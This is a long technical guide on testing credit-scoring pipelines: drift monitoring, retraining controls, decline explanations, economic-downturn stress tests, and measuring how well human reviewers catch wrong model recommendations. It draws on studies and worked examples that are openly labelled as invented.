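| Changed measurement | Add one credit inquiry to every file | PSI for that variable moves, and staff trace the cause |
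| No change | Replay the original data | No alarm; any that sounds is false |

To simulate population drift, changing how often certain real applicants are selected works better than altering their data. Solozobov added random noise to incomes, debt ratios and card use, which can create combinations that no real applicant has. Solozobov acknowledges that adding noise while leaving the outcomes unchanged also changes the relation between the data and default.

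The tester repeats each replay with drifts of different sizes and starting dates, and records the share of runs with an alarm, the detection delay and the number of false alarms a year. Runs without an alarm must stay in the results, because comparing delays only for detected drifts can make a worse monitor look better. For example, a monitor that catches only the 20 most obvious of 100 drifts, after a median of two months, would look better than one that catches 90 after a median of five.

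In a published test of this sort, Solozobov combined the four monitors into one severity score. Even without injected drift, the score had reached "critical" by 2011 because the model from 2008 no longer matched the applicants. It stayed there through 2018, so it could not signal any new problem. The injected noise changed the combined score in only one of ten years, and in 2013 it even moved two of the four monitors in the reassuring direction. The test was severe, since few lenders would leave a model and its reference group unchanged for ten years, but testers should check for alarms that have already been on for months.

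Shoeibi and colleagues tested a monitor for concept drift, a change in the relation between data and default. They trained a second model on loans from 2016 and measured how much better it ranked other 2016 loans than the model from 2013 did. A large gap would mean that drift had occurred. They then altered outcomes according to the borrowers' debt ratio and credit score, at three strengths. The gap grew each time, but the monitor responded clearly only at the highest strength, which changed 9.2% of the outcomes, and only for random forests. At the middle strength, which changed 4.6%, the gap stayed below the limit. The small gap in the unaltered data (0.008 to 0.016) therefore rules out a large change but not a moderate one. They set their limits before running the tests but chose some details of how to combine the results afterwards.

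The replay should also test whether people act on its alerts, so it should send them through the normal channels, marked so that nobody changes real lending because of them. The tester records when someone opens the alert, who decides what to do and when the change would take effect. If the alert arrives at the end of May but the responsible committee doesn't meet until the end of August, the invented lender loses another two million euros in the meantime. The tester should also check whether the response is appropriate. For the extra credit inquiry, the right response is to find the cause and correct the variable, and building a new model would be a mistake.

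### Retraining can fail too

Retraining, which means building the model again on newer data, may not correct drift, because the newer data may not contain it. The invented lender's drift started in January, but at the end of May the lender has full twelve-month outcomes only for loans granted by the end of the previous May. A model retrained in June would therefore learn the old relation again, and it would pass its tests because the test loans also predate the drift.

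Using more recent loans creates other errors. For example, a lender might approve 1,000 three-year loans and find after one year that 40 have defaulted, 100 have been repaid early, and 860 are still running. If the lender drops the running loans because their outcome is not final, the default rate appears to be 40 out of 140, or 29%. If it adds loans that are only three months old and counts every running loan as repaid, recent applicants look much safer than they are. The lender avoids both errors by observing every loan for the same period after approval and excluding loans that are not yet that old.

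A smaller correction may be better in the meantime. The invented lender could lower its cutoff for automatic approval from 8% to 6.4% as soon as early arrears confirm the drift, then adjust the constant in the PD formula when more outcomes arrive. Shoeibi and colleagues likewise suggest testing a recalibration before retraining if the model's ranking of borrowers is stable. In their data, even a model trained on the 2016 loans ranked borrowers only slightly better than the old one. They did not test whether trying recalibration first improves lending decisions.

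If the lender does retrain, it needs a control between the new model and live decisions. The framework by Ahmed compares the retrained model with the current one, checks the training data for drift and releases the new model only if it passes every test. It can also start retraining automatically and return to an earlier version. The framework has two weaknesses for credit. A drift check that rejects any unusual training data would block retraining just when the applicants have changed. And if the test data contain the same mislabelled loans as the training data, the worse model can score higher. The lender should therefore keep a separate set of loans with complete outcomes, and a person should decide whether drift in the training data is a fault or the reason for retraining.

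The tester can check this control by submitting models that should fail, such as one trained with all running loans counted as repaid. The tester can also run the current and new models on last month's 20,000 applications and list the people whose outcome changes. Total approvals may stay at 12,000 while 900 applicants gain approval and 900 others lose it. The lender has no repayment record for most of the 900 who gain approval, so the new model's test results are least reliable for them.

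Retraining often resets the reference group for PSI, which can hide a slow drift. If scores move by a quarter of a standard deviation each year, each year's PSI against the previous year is about 0.06 and never reaches 0.10. After four years the scores have moved by a full standard deviation, and the PSI against the original group is about 1.0. A lender that keeps only the original group risks the permanent alarm in Solozobov's test, so it needs both a recent group to detect sudden changes and an old one to measure the total drift.

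### Whether the stated reasons still hold

Drift can also affect the reasons a lender gives to declined applicants. Many lenders derive them with SHAP, a method that divides the difference between an applicant's prediction and the average for a reference group among the input fields. In a simple logistic regression with unrelated fields, each field's contribution to *z* is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average. The same applicant can therefore receive a different main reason when only the reference group changes, as in this invented case:

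| Field | Applicant | Average, old group | Contribution | Average, recent group | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income that goes to debt (weight 0.04 per percentage point) | 35% | 25% | 0.40 | 22% | 0.52 |
| Age of oldest account (weight −0.10 per year) | 3 years | 9 years | 0.60 | 6 years | 0.30 |

The main reason for the decline is a short credit history when the applicant is compared with the old group, but high debt when the applicant is compared with the recent group. The model, the applicant and the PD are the same in both comparisons. Neither reason is false, but they suggest different next steps for the applicant.

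Shivogo (2025), in *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift*, tracked such explanations on data from 2015 to 2024, retraining the model each year on all earlier years. The default rate rose from about 15% to more than 23%, while AUC stayed between 0.63 and 0.66. At most one of the ten most important fields was replaced from one year to the next. The order of the fields changed more, with about 12% of all pairs switching places in the least stable year. In downturns, income and employment became more influential and the credit score became less influential. Replacing the fixed reference group with a sliding window of recent applicants gave the most consistent explanations.

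The paper refers to "simulated recessionary conditions", so its data appear to be simulated and its figures may not apply to a real lender. Shivogo also measured each field's average importance across many applicants, which can stay the same while individual reasons change. An explanation that stays the same can also be wrong, because the relation between income and default may have changed.

A tester can examine the notices more directly by keeping the model fixed, recalculating the reasons for several hundred declined applications with an old reference group and a recent one, and counting how many main reasons change. If many do, the lender needs to choose a reference group deliberately and record the choice with each notice. The tester can also replace the value behind the stated reason with a typical approved applicant's value and run the application again. The probability of default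 should fall, usually by more than when the tester replaces a field that the notice does not mention.

Both checks show only whether the stated reason matches the model's behavior. After concept drift, a notice may correctly state that the model declined someone for a short credit history, even though such people no longer default more often than others. To detect this, the lender has to compare recent outcomes for borrowers with short and long histories whose applications are otherwise similar. It can do this only for people it approved, so a reason that almost always leads to refusal is the hardest to check.

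## Testing behaviour in an economic downturn

A recession causes drift that comes quickly, affects most borrowers at once and happens too rarely for a lender to learn much from experience. Many lenders have built their models on data from calmer years. A tester can simulate a downturn by changing past applications and their outcomes to fit an economic scenario and then running them through the pipeline.

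Banks already run capital stress tests, which estimate how much they would lose on their existing loans and whether their capital would cover the losses. These tests usually make a simple assumption about new lending, for example that the bank replaces every repaid loan with a similar one. A pipeline test checks which applicants the software would approve, refer or decline during the downturn. A bank can have enough capital to cover losses on its existing loans while its software goes on approving people who won't be able to repay.

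### From a scenario to changed applications

Rising unemployment, higher interest rates and falling incomes change the data of some applicants. They also raise the risk for people whose data look the same as before, since someone approved today may lose their job next month. The tester has to build in both effects, and also has to separate an applicant's true situation from what the pipeline receives:

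| Part of the scenario | Change in the applicant's true situation | What reaches the pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rises | Some applicants lose their pay and live on benefits or savings | Account data show it within a month or so, an old payslip doesn't, and the bureau shows it only after missed payments |
| Interest rates rise | Instalments go up on variable-rate debts and on the new loan | The new instalment at once, the others when those lenders report them |
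| Prices rise faster than pay | Less money remains after living costs | Nothing, if the affordability rule counts only housing and debt |

The invented applicant from the first section earns 2,500 euros a month and has 1,100 left after housing and debt payments. If the applicant's pay falls by 10%, 850 euros remain, which still satisfies the affordability rule. The share of income that goes to debt rises from 20% to 22.2%. With the weight of 0.04 per percentage point from the previous section, the PD rises from 6% to 6.5%.

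The tester then applies the general rise in risk to the odds of default, PD / (1 − PD), because multiplying the PD itself could push a risky applicant's PD above 100%. If the scenario multiplies the odds by 1.8, this applicant's true PD is 11.2%, but the pipeline still uses 6.5% and approves the loan. If the payslip predates the pay cut, the pipeline uses 6%.

The factor must cover only the risk that the changed data do not already explain, or the tester will count the pay cut twice. A lender can estimate the factor from its own history. It applies one frozen model to several years of loans and finds, for each year, the constant in *z* that makes predicted defaults match actual defaults. A constant of 0.59 corresponds to a factor of 1.8.

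Upstart, a US company that supplies models to more than 100 banks and credit unions, publishes a similar estimate called the Upstart Macro Index. Upstart says it isolates the economy's effect on defaults by including calendar time as a variable in the model. The index is a multiplier for default rates, so a lender cannot use it directly to multiply odds. At a PD of 4%, multiplying the PD by an index of 1.25 gives 5%, and multiplying the odds by 1.25 gives almost the same PD. At a PD of 30%, the results are 37.5% and 34.9%. The index also describes Upstart's own borrowers, who may differ from another lender's.

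### Two opposite failures

If a downturn multiplies default odds by 1.8, an applicant's PD of 4.6% rises to 8%, the invented lender's cutoff for automatic approval. A model that ignores the change keeps automatically approving applicants with a stated PD between 4.6% and 8%, although their true PD is now above the cutoff. If the model instead reacts to a false sign of a downturn, it denies these applicants automatic approval without cause.

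The tester should run four cases, with and without a real downturn, and in each with a model that reacts and one that does not. The applicants' data stay the same in every run. The table uses invented figures for one month of lending, in which the lender approves 12,000 applications automatically. Of these, 4,500 have a probability of default (PD) between 4.6% and 8%, and each default costs 5,600 euros.

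| | Normal month | Downturn, model ignores it | No downturn, model reacts | Downturn, model reacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approvals | 12,000 | 12,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Referrals | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,650 | 4,650 |
| Declines | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7,850 | 7,850 |
| Defaults among automatic approvals | 480 | 833 | 216 | 379 |
| Default rate | 4.0% | 6.9% | 2.9% | 5.1% |
| Expected loss, million euros | 2.7 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
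| Earliest alarm | None | Early arrears, after about four months | Approval count, next day | Approval count, next day |

A lender with a single cutoff would refuse 4,500 applicants because of the false signal. Here those applicants go to a reviewer, who may still approve them. The false signal most hurts the 2,850 applicants whom a reviewer would normally have seen. The pipeline now declines them outright, because the 14% cutoff has in effect dropped to 8.3%.

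When the model ignores the downturn, approvals and PSI stay normal, so the lender can't detect the problem until early arrears appear. By the end of April, when January's loans have three months of history, the lender has made four months of such loans and added 7.9 million euros of expected losses. By the second day, it would already have passed its limit of 1.6 million euros for lending against policy. No control based on repayments could work fast enough to keep the lender within that limit, so it needs a separate control for economic change and someone with the authority to tighten cutoffs before the arrears appear.

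If the model reacts to a downturn that is not real, an alarm goes off at once, but the approval count looks the same as it would in a real downturn. Later repayments also do not settle whether the downturn was real, because they come only from the safer applicants whom the model still approved.

### Credit scores during the 2020 pandemic

In April 2020 US unemployment reached a record 14.8%, yet credit scores rose. Kowalik, Liu and Wang (2021) found in *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak* that the average household score, which had been flat at about 712, rose seven points by September. The score at the 5th percentile rose by 16 points, while the score at the 95th barely changed.

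The CARES Act, a US relief law, let many borrowers pause payments. Lenders had to report paused accounts as "current" instead of past due (Goodman, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*). According to Kowalik and colleagues, a household with no other arrears lost 13.7 credit score points in 2019 when it missed a first quarter of mortgage payments. In 2020, a household in a payment pause lost 0.9 points.

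Goodman and colleagues attribute the overall rise in scores largely to the payment pauses, while Kowalik and colleagues attribute it mainly to people using less of their card limits as government payments arrived and lockdowns reduced spending. Kowalik and colleagues calculate that fewer than 2% of households had paused their mortgage payments, so without the protection the average score would still have risen by 4.14 points from March to June, instead of 4.4. But they left out student loans, whose payments the government had suspended on a large scale, so the pauses may have contributed more than they calculated.

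Whichever explanation is right, bureau data made some borrowers look safer than they were, while the unemployment rate overstated the risk of default. *The Role of Credit Scores* notes that default rates stayed unusually low through the recession and recovery, probably because of the payment pauses, reduced spending and government support, and that card delinquencies began to rise only at the end of 2021. A lender that had predicted defaults from 14.8% unemployment using the pattern of earlier recessions would have expected far more losses in 2020 than occurred. Testers should therefore run each scenario with and without government support.

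In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks, and more than a third reported that the pandemic had hurt the performance of their machine-learning models, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. The survey was not limited to credit models.

To test for hidden distress, the tester takes past applicants who were behind on a loan, changes the loan's status in the bureau file to "current" and runs the applications again. The altered files will pass format, range and freshness checks, but a paused loan can still be detected from its balance. Kowalik and colleagues looked for loans reported as current whose balance had not fallen for three months. A lender can do the same if the bureau supplies past balances, or it can check the account data for a missing instalment. The invented applicant's account should show a monthly payment of 250 euros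 for the car loan. If the payment is missing, referring the application is better than declining it, since a pause does not prove that the applicant cannot repay. A lender that receives only a score can add about 13 points to the scores of such applicants and count how many outcomes change.

### Upstart's third quarter of 2025

Upstart designs its models to respond quickly to the economy. In the third quarter of 2025 it received more than two million applications, over 30% more than in the previous quarter, but its conversion rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart's managers explained that the models had responded to economic signals by approving fewer people and raising interest rates (*UPST Earnings Call Transcript*, 2025). The company's index rose by almost 0.2 points during the quarter before falling back.

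Upstart (2025) defines the conversion rate as the number of loans divided by the number of legitimate rate inquiries, so it falls when people turn down a more expensive offer as well as when fewer are approved. The company had also just started to include inquiries about home loans, which it says would have lowered earlier rates by less than half a percentage point. Managers nevertheless attributed most of the decline to a drop in approvals. At the old conversion rate, the same inquiries would have produced about 69,000 more loans than the 428,056 Upstart reported. That difference probably overstates the model's effect, because the company's marketing had also attracted people who were less likely to be approved.

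It is hard to tell how much of the signal was false. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, said the model was "maybe overreacting" and argued this was better than reacting too little. Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error and expected a new calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings. Upstart later changed how the index treats partly written-off loans and recalculated past values (Upstart, 2026). The revised index "generally declined" over the nine months to January 2026, which included the summer in question. That decline is consistent with an exaggerated signal but does not rule out a brief real rise.

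An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025) found Upstart's explanation confusing and at odds with the wider market. Upstart pointed to strong repayments, but an overcautious model would produce those too, as the third column of the table shows. Investors have sued over both kinds of error, though their complaints are not evidence of how the model behaved. Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) describes an April 2026 complaint alleging that the model overreacted to bad economic news. Another complaint, summarised by the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse, alleges that the model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates.

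A tester can measure how strongly a model reacts to noise. Suppose the invented lender multiplies all default odds by the ratio of actual to expected early arrears. It expects 120 early-arrears cases a month, and chance alone moves the count by about 9% in a typical month. A ratio of 1.09 lowers the effective cutoff for automatic approval from 8% to 7.4%. If 600 applicants fall between those cutoffs, the lender refers them instead of approving them automatically, even though the underlying risk has not changed. Averaging over three months reduces the typical swing to about 5% but delays the response to a real downturn. The tester can measure both the false reactions and the delay with the drift replays from the previous section.

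These replays have to use the economic data available on the day of each decision. Upstart (2026) revised its reading for April 2026 from 1.46 to 1.43, and a replay with the corrected figure would use information the model did not have at the time.

The test should also establish who can intervene when the model reacts to a false signal. Girouard told investors that "we don't overrule the model". Under such a policy, a false signal affects applicants until new data correct it or the company changes the model.

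### Reverse stress testing

An ordinary stress test starts with a scenario and calculates the result, so it can miss a milder scenario that does as much damage. A reverse stress test starts with a result the lender could not tolerate and searches for the mildest scenario that produces it:

min *d*(*s*) such that *H*(*s*) ≥ *H*\*.

Here *s* is a scenario, *d*(*s*) measures how far it is from today's economy, *H*(*s*) is the harm when the scenario runs through the pipeline with all controls working, and *H*\* is the level at which harm becomes intolerable.

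Suppose the invented lender cannot tolerate an expected loss above 4 million euros on one month's automatic approvals. It reaches that limit at 714 defaults, which happens if the odds of default rise by a factor of about 1.52 and the model does not react. The lender estimates that each additional percentage point of unemployment multiplies the odds by 1.15, and each additional point on interest rates multiplies them by 1.08. It would therefore reach the limit if unemployment alone rose by 3 points, or if interest rates alone rose by 5.4. If one-point rises in the two are equally unusual and independent of each other, the mildest combination that reaches the limit is a rise of 2.3 points in unemployment and 1.3 points in interest rates. A lender that tested each factor separately would miss this combination and overestimate its safety margin.

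The search depends on how the lender measures mildness. Unemployment and interest rates rarely move independently, so the lender should treat combinations that have often occurred together as milder. It can also vary the age of the bureau data, the size of the referral queue or the share of manipulated applications in the search. Baviskar found, on weak evidence, that manipulated applications do more damage under stress.

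Wrongful refusals need a separate reverse test. Suppose the lender's 3,000 monthly referrals are spread evenly between predicted default risks of 8% and 14%. A false signal that raises the odds of default by 20% would lower the effective decline cutoff from 14% to about 12%. The pipeline would then decline about 1,000 people a month whom a reviewer would otherwise have seen.

### When many lenders use the same model

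A lender that tests only its own system assumes that other lenders' behaviour will stay the same. That assumption is weak if many lenders buy the same score or model, because they may all tighten lending at the same time. Suppose people who would repay a loan each apply to four lenders, and each lender wrongly refuses 10% of them. All four lenders would refuse one applicant in 10,000 if their errors were independent, but one in ten if they used the same model, data and cutoff.

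Simultaneous refusals could also cause defaults. Borrowers on Upstart's platform use personal loans mainly to refinance existing debt. People who cannot refinance may fall behind on their old debts, and a model that treats those arrears as a sign of a worsening economy would tighten credit further. Upstart's 2025 figures do not show whether this happened. More than 100 lenders may use its models, but they can set different requirements, and many borrowers can go to lenders outside the platform.

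A single lender can test part of the problem. If its competitors tighten and it does not, it will receive more of the applicants they refuse. The tester can simulate this by raising the share of applicants with several recent inquiries and no new loan. But the outcomes in a replay come from a time when other lenders were still lending, so the tester can only guess how many borrowers would have defaulted if those lenders had stopped. Measuring how often lenders refuse the same people requires running one set of applications through several lenders' pipelines. A vendor could do this for its own customers, and a supervisor could do it across vendors, perhaps as part of the AI-specific stress tests that British MPs have called for.

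## Testing human review and overrides

Several safeguards in the earlier tests depend on the same human reviewers. The pipeline sends them an application when an income is missing, a payslip looks altered or payments on a car loan have stopped. This helps only if the reviewer notices what the software got wrong and can change the outcome. A lender can measure how often that happens, but the override rate, which it probably already has, is a poor measure.

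### Referrals and overrides

A reviewer can override the system to approve an application or to decline one. The lender should count these separately, because a mistaken approval loses the lender money, while a mistaken decline denies a creditworthy borrower a loan. It should also count overrides separately from referrals. A rise in referrals usually comes from the data or the cutoffs, while a rise in overrides suggests a problem with the reviewers or a model they no longer trust.

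Reviewers can override a recommendation only if the referral includes one. Suppose the invented lender recommends approval for referred applicants with a PD from 8% to 11% and decline for those from 11% to 14%. Each group contains 1,500 of its 3,000 monthly referrals. Reviewers depart from the recommendation in 180 cases (6%), declining 90 applicants recommended for approval and approving 90 recommended for decline.

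| Record | Referral | Override towards approval | Override towards decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason code | Why the pipeline referred the case, such as a missing income | What the recommendation got wrong, such as a debt already repaid | What the recommendation missed, such as an undeclared loan |
| Evidence seen | Documents the reviewer opened, and when | The document that supports the change | The document that supports the change |
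| Authority | Reviewer's name and lending limit | Anyone else who had to agree | Anyone else who had to agree |
| Later repayment | Known if the applicant borrows | Known if the applicant borrows | Unknown, because there is no loan |

A tester can check an override reason such as "debt already repaid" against the file, but can't check "reviewer's judgement". The software should log which documents the reviewer opened, because people don't remember this reliably. If a reviewer cites a payslip that nobody opened, the stated reason can't be the real one. The lender should also store the probability of default, recommendation and explanation as they appeared on the screen, since a later version of the model may produce different ones.

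### What override rates can and cannot show

Comparing reviewers is fair only if they receive similar cases, so the lender should assign referrals at random. With ten reviewers each handling 300 referrals a month, the average reviewer makes 18 overrides, with a standard deviation of about 4 from chance alone. Most reviewers should therefore make between 10 and 26. Even if all ten worked identically, there would be about a 32% chance that at least one fell outside that range in a given month. Chance would not plausibly explain a reviewer making only three overrides, so the tester should read some of that person's files.

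Branches serve different customers, so the tester should compare their rates only among cases with similar PDs and the same reason for referral. The same applies to groups of applicants. Suppose the 1,500 people recommended for approval include 800 men and 700 women, and reviewers decline 36 of the men (4.5%) and 54 of the women (7.7%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one month in a hundred. The tester should then check whether the women had higher PDs or more missing documents, and compare the reason codes. The tester should also compare overrides towards approval in this way, because applicants in a group that receives fewer favourable exceptions are unlikely to find out.

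A low override rate may mean that the model is good or that reviewers aren't paying attention. Let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn by mistake. The override rate is

*o* = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

If reviewers never overturn a right recommendation, an override rate of 2% could mean that 2% of recommendations are wrong and reviewers catch all of them, or that 20% are wrong and reviewers catch one in ten. A high rate is just as ambiguous, because most of the overrides may be reviewers' mistakes. The lender needs a separate way to measure the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers catch (*c*) and the share of right ones they overturn (*f*).

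### Planting wrong recommendations among real referrals

The tester can measure *c* by placing applications with known wrong recommendations in the reviewers' normal queue and counting how many they catch. The lending policy has to determine the right outcome in each case. For example, an invented applicant's tenancy agreement may show a rent of 1,400 euros, which breaks the affordability rule, while the affordability calculation shows a rent of zero and the system recommends approval. The set should also contain wrong recommendations to decline. To measure *f*, the tester adds similar files with correct recommendations. Without them, a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would score perfectly on *c*.

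The planted applicants must be invented, and a hidden mark on each file must block every notice, payment and bureau query before the reviewer's decision takes effect. A reviewer may phone the employer named on a payslip, so someone on the test team has to answer that number. Somebody outside the review team keeps the list of planted cases. Reviewers should know that the lender runs such tests, but not when. The lender should plant few enough files that real applicants don't wait longer. Planting only a few also helps because reviewers who come across an error in every third file will look harder than usual.

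A reviewer catches an error by changing the outcome and giving a reason that matches the error. Declining the applicant with the false rent figure because their job looks insecure doesn't count. The tester can also count a request for proof of rent as a catch, because the reply would expose the error.

Suppose the invented lender plants 60 wrong and 200 right recommendations among three months of referrals. Reviewers catch 33 of the 60 wrong ones, or 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 67%. The lender can rule out that reviewers catch nearly everything, but can't conclude that they catch more than half. The interval assumes that the 60 results are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if two or three reviewers account for most of the misses. A reviewer who catches three of six planted errors has an interval of about 19% to 81%, which is too wide to justify disciplining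 or rewarding individual reviewers on this result.

The total also depends on which errors the tester chose:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rent in the tenancy agreement differs from rent in the calculation | 20 | 17 |
| Bureau file belongs to another person with the same name | 20 | 11 |
| Bank statement shows instalments on a loan that appears nowhere else | 20 | 5 |

A test with only the first kind of error would have produced a catch rate of 85%. The tester should therefore decide the mix of errors before the test and report the catch rate for each kind separately.

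With *c* and *f*, the lender can estimate how many real recommendations are wrong. Epidemiologists use the same calculation to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If reviewers overturn 6 of the 200 right recommendations, *f* is 3%, and solving the equation for *w* gives

*w* = (*o* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.06 − 0.03) / (0.55 − 0.03) ≈ 5.8%.

That is about 173 wrong recommendations a month, of which reviewers miss about 78. If half of the missed ones are wrong approvals, those approvals come to about 310,000 euros a month. The estimate is rough, because even with 200 cases *f* could be as high as 6%, and reviewers' mistakes would then explain every override. It also assumes the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones.

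### Varying workload, time and the explanation

The tester can repeat the test under different conditions, most obviously different workloads, to learn why reviewers miss errors. Each of the ten reviewers handles about 15 referrals a day, which leaves 30 minutes for each referral. When the income feed in the earlier example failed, referring every affected case would have added 1,360 referrals in a month. Each reviewer would then have had 22 referrals a day and about 21 minutes for each. The tester should try this load on invented and closed cases in the copy environment, because making reviewers rush through real applications would harm applicants. The tester can also keep the workload the same and vary the time of day, for example by comparing how often reviewers miss errors planted early and late in a shift.

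To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 55% to 40%, the tester needs to plant about 170 wrong recommendations in each condition. If the tester has only 60 in total, testing one condition well is better than comparing six.

The explanation on the reviewer's screen is cheap to change, but the change can make review worse. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, tested four explanations on 8,860 adults in an online experiment. The participants imagined themselves as five invented loan applicants and either accepted or challenged an algorithm's decision, earning money for correct answers. Two decisions were right and three were wrongful rejections. One explanation listed all the data available to the algorithm, and another listed only the factors it had used and their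 importance. A third combined parts of both, and the fourth added the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people challenged each wrong decision, and how many felt confident that they could challenge one:

| | All data | Factors used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm used wrong data | 92% | 94% | 94% | 92% |
| Algorithm relied too much on one factor | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
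| Algorithm ignored a relevant factor | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Confident they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but were worse at judging its decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may hide errors, or that once shown a rule, people check whether the algorithm followed it and don't ask whether the rule makes sense.

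The percentages won't carry over to loan officers, because the participants were members of the public and three of the five decisions were wrong. For two of those three, "wrong" meant that the decision differed from the researchers' own simplified prediction. But the pattern is a good reason to plant errors of omission as well as mismatched figures, and not to rely on reviewers' opinions of a new screen.

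Experiments with professional loan evaluators have found more benefit from explanations. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that Lu describes in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Showing evaluators the main factors behind a recommendation hardly changed how often they disagreed with it, but their disagreements became more accurate. They corrected the algorithm mainly when its factors seemed to contradict each other. According to Lu, wrongful rejections fell without a significant rise in risky approvals, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. The interview gives no effect sizes. *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang) likewise reports that decisions at an Asian microloan company improved when evaluators had both a lot of information and an explanation.

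Differences in experience, the kind of explanation, or the share of wrong decisions may explain why these results differ from the British ones. A lender can't tell from the published work which applies to its own reviewers. To compare explanations, it can show half of the planted cases with the current explanation and half with the proposed one. It could also try having reviewers record their own decision before they see the recommendation.

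### Whether discretion adds information or error

The case for letting people override a model is that they can find out things it can't, for example by phoning an employer or reading a letter that explains a missed payment. *Rise of the Machines*, a presentation on automated underwriting at a large US car lender, cites research in which human underwriters used more nuanced information when credit files were thin. But it also cites evidence that loan officers manipulate data to get applications approved. Reviewers may also be tired, prejudiced or overconfident, while a model at least treats identical data the same way.

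*Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) provides the best-known evidence in favour of discretion. It studies companies that deliver goods to business customers and let them pay later. The working paper, *Machine + Man* (2019), covers 428 of these lenders and close to 500,000 borrowers. All the lenders received credit scores and recommended credit limits from the same platform. In November 2018 the researchers gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, and told them to use it to add their expertise and private information.

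Lenders with the slider didn't lend more in total, but their average deviation from the recommendations grew by 18% more than the control group's. Over the next two months, payment defaults in their portfolios fell by 13% more. The improvement came from private firms without social media accounts, presumably because the model had little information about these firms. For listed companies and for private firms with such accounts, the model did just as well without the extra discretion.

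These results are weaker evidence for a consumer lender than they may seem. A "default" here could be a payment a few days late. The platform didn't save the slider's movements, so Costello and colleagues inferred its use from the amounts lent. One of the researchers sat on the platform's advisory board. In the working paper, lenders with the slider did worse when many lenders competed for a borrower, possibly because they accepted more risk to win sales. The abstract of the published version says only that the effects were stronger in competitive markets.

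Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private information explains the results, because the additional deviations were concentrated on newer clients, about whom a lender has had less time to learn. He considers whether the slider simply drew attention to certain decisions. Costello and colleagues had an answer in their working paper, where they report that lenders told them they investigate new customers closely, while the model has few past transactions to learn from. Both explanations fit the data. In either case, the invented lender's reviewers have less to add, because they have never dealt with most of their applicants.

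*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a lender to small businesses whose loan officers decide after seeing a model's recommendation. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, slides on the same study, the Chinese company let people decide alone until 2020 and the model alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The officers added more profit where they used more soft information, meaning facts that don't fit into a data field, and less where their own interests conflicted with the company's.

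The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from banking and half from human resources, to test whether they correct a discriminatory system. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, and an earlier conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, gives the details.

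The researchers first had 528 other people play applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received a stake that tripled in value and then chose how much to return to the lender. The professionals picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Those in banking earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had returned. One group decided without a model. A second received recommendations from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and a third from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had and warned the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

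Participants followed both models to the same limited extent. Even when the model's output clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. As a result, they earned no more than people without a model, although most would have earned significantly more by always following the model. Without a model, participants slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, and the generic one reversed it. The generic model also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

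Reviewers can reject enough of a model's advice to lose its benefits and still absorb its bias. A high override rate therefore does not prove that a lender's reviewers are correcting discrimination. However, the choices in the experiment did not affect real borrowers, and participants had only six facts about each applicant. They had no original documents to check for errors, so the experiment measured how much people rely on a model, not how well they would check a loan file.

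### What repayment can settle

Discretion helps a lender only if its reviewers' overrides predict repayment better than the PD does. For overrides towards approval, the lender can check this after a year. The invented lender makes 1,080 loans a year through such overrides, with an average PD of 12.5%, so it expects 135 defaults. If only 100 occur, the shortfall is more than three standard deviations, which suggests that reviewers picked better applicants than the model could.

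But the model may also overstate the risk of everyone in this range. The lender can check this with the 16,920 referred applicants whom reviewers approved in line with the recommendation. If those applicants default about as often as their PDs predict, the reviewers probably did add information. If they also default about 25% less often than predicted, the reviewers did no better than picking at random, and the lender should recalibrate the model.

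*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) divides loan officers' decisions into a part explained by recorded data and a part that reflects unrecorded soft information. A lender can do the same by predicting its reviewers' decisions from the fields on their screen. If the unexplained part predicts repayment, the reviewers know something useful, and the lender could consider recording it. If the unexplained part doesn't predict repayment, the overrides may be noise, but bias is the likelier explanation if that part also differs between men and women with similar repayment.

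Overrides towards decline leave no repayment record, so a reviewer who turns down 90 sound applicants will never see evidence of the mistake. But if the lender assigns cases at random, it can compare lenient reviewers with strict ones. Suppose that, over a year, the five more lenient reviewers approve 9,450 of their 18,000 referrals, and 917 of these borrowers default. The five stricter reviewers approve 8,550, with 804 defaults. The lenient group's 900 additional loans account for 113 additional defaults, or 12.6%. This is hardly worse than the average PD of applicants whom the model recommends declining, so the strict reviewers don't seem to have spotted unusually bad risks.

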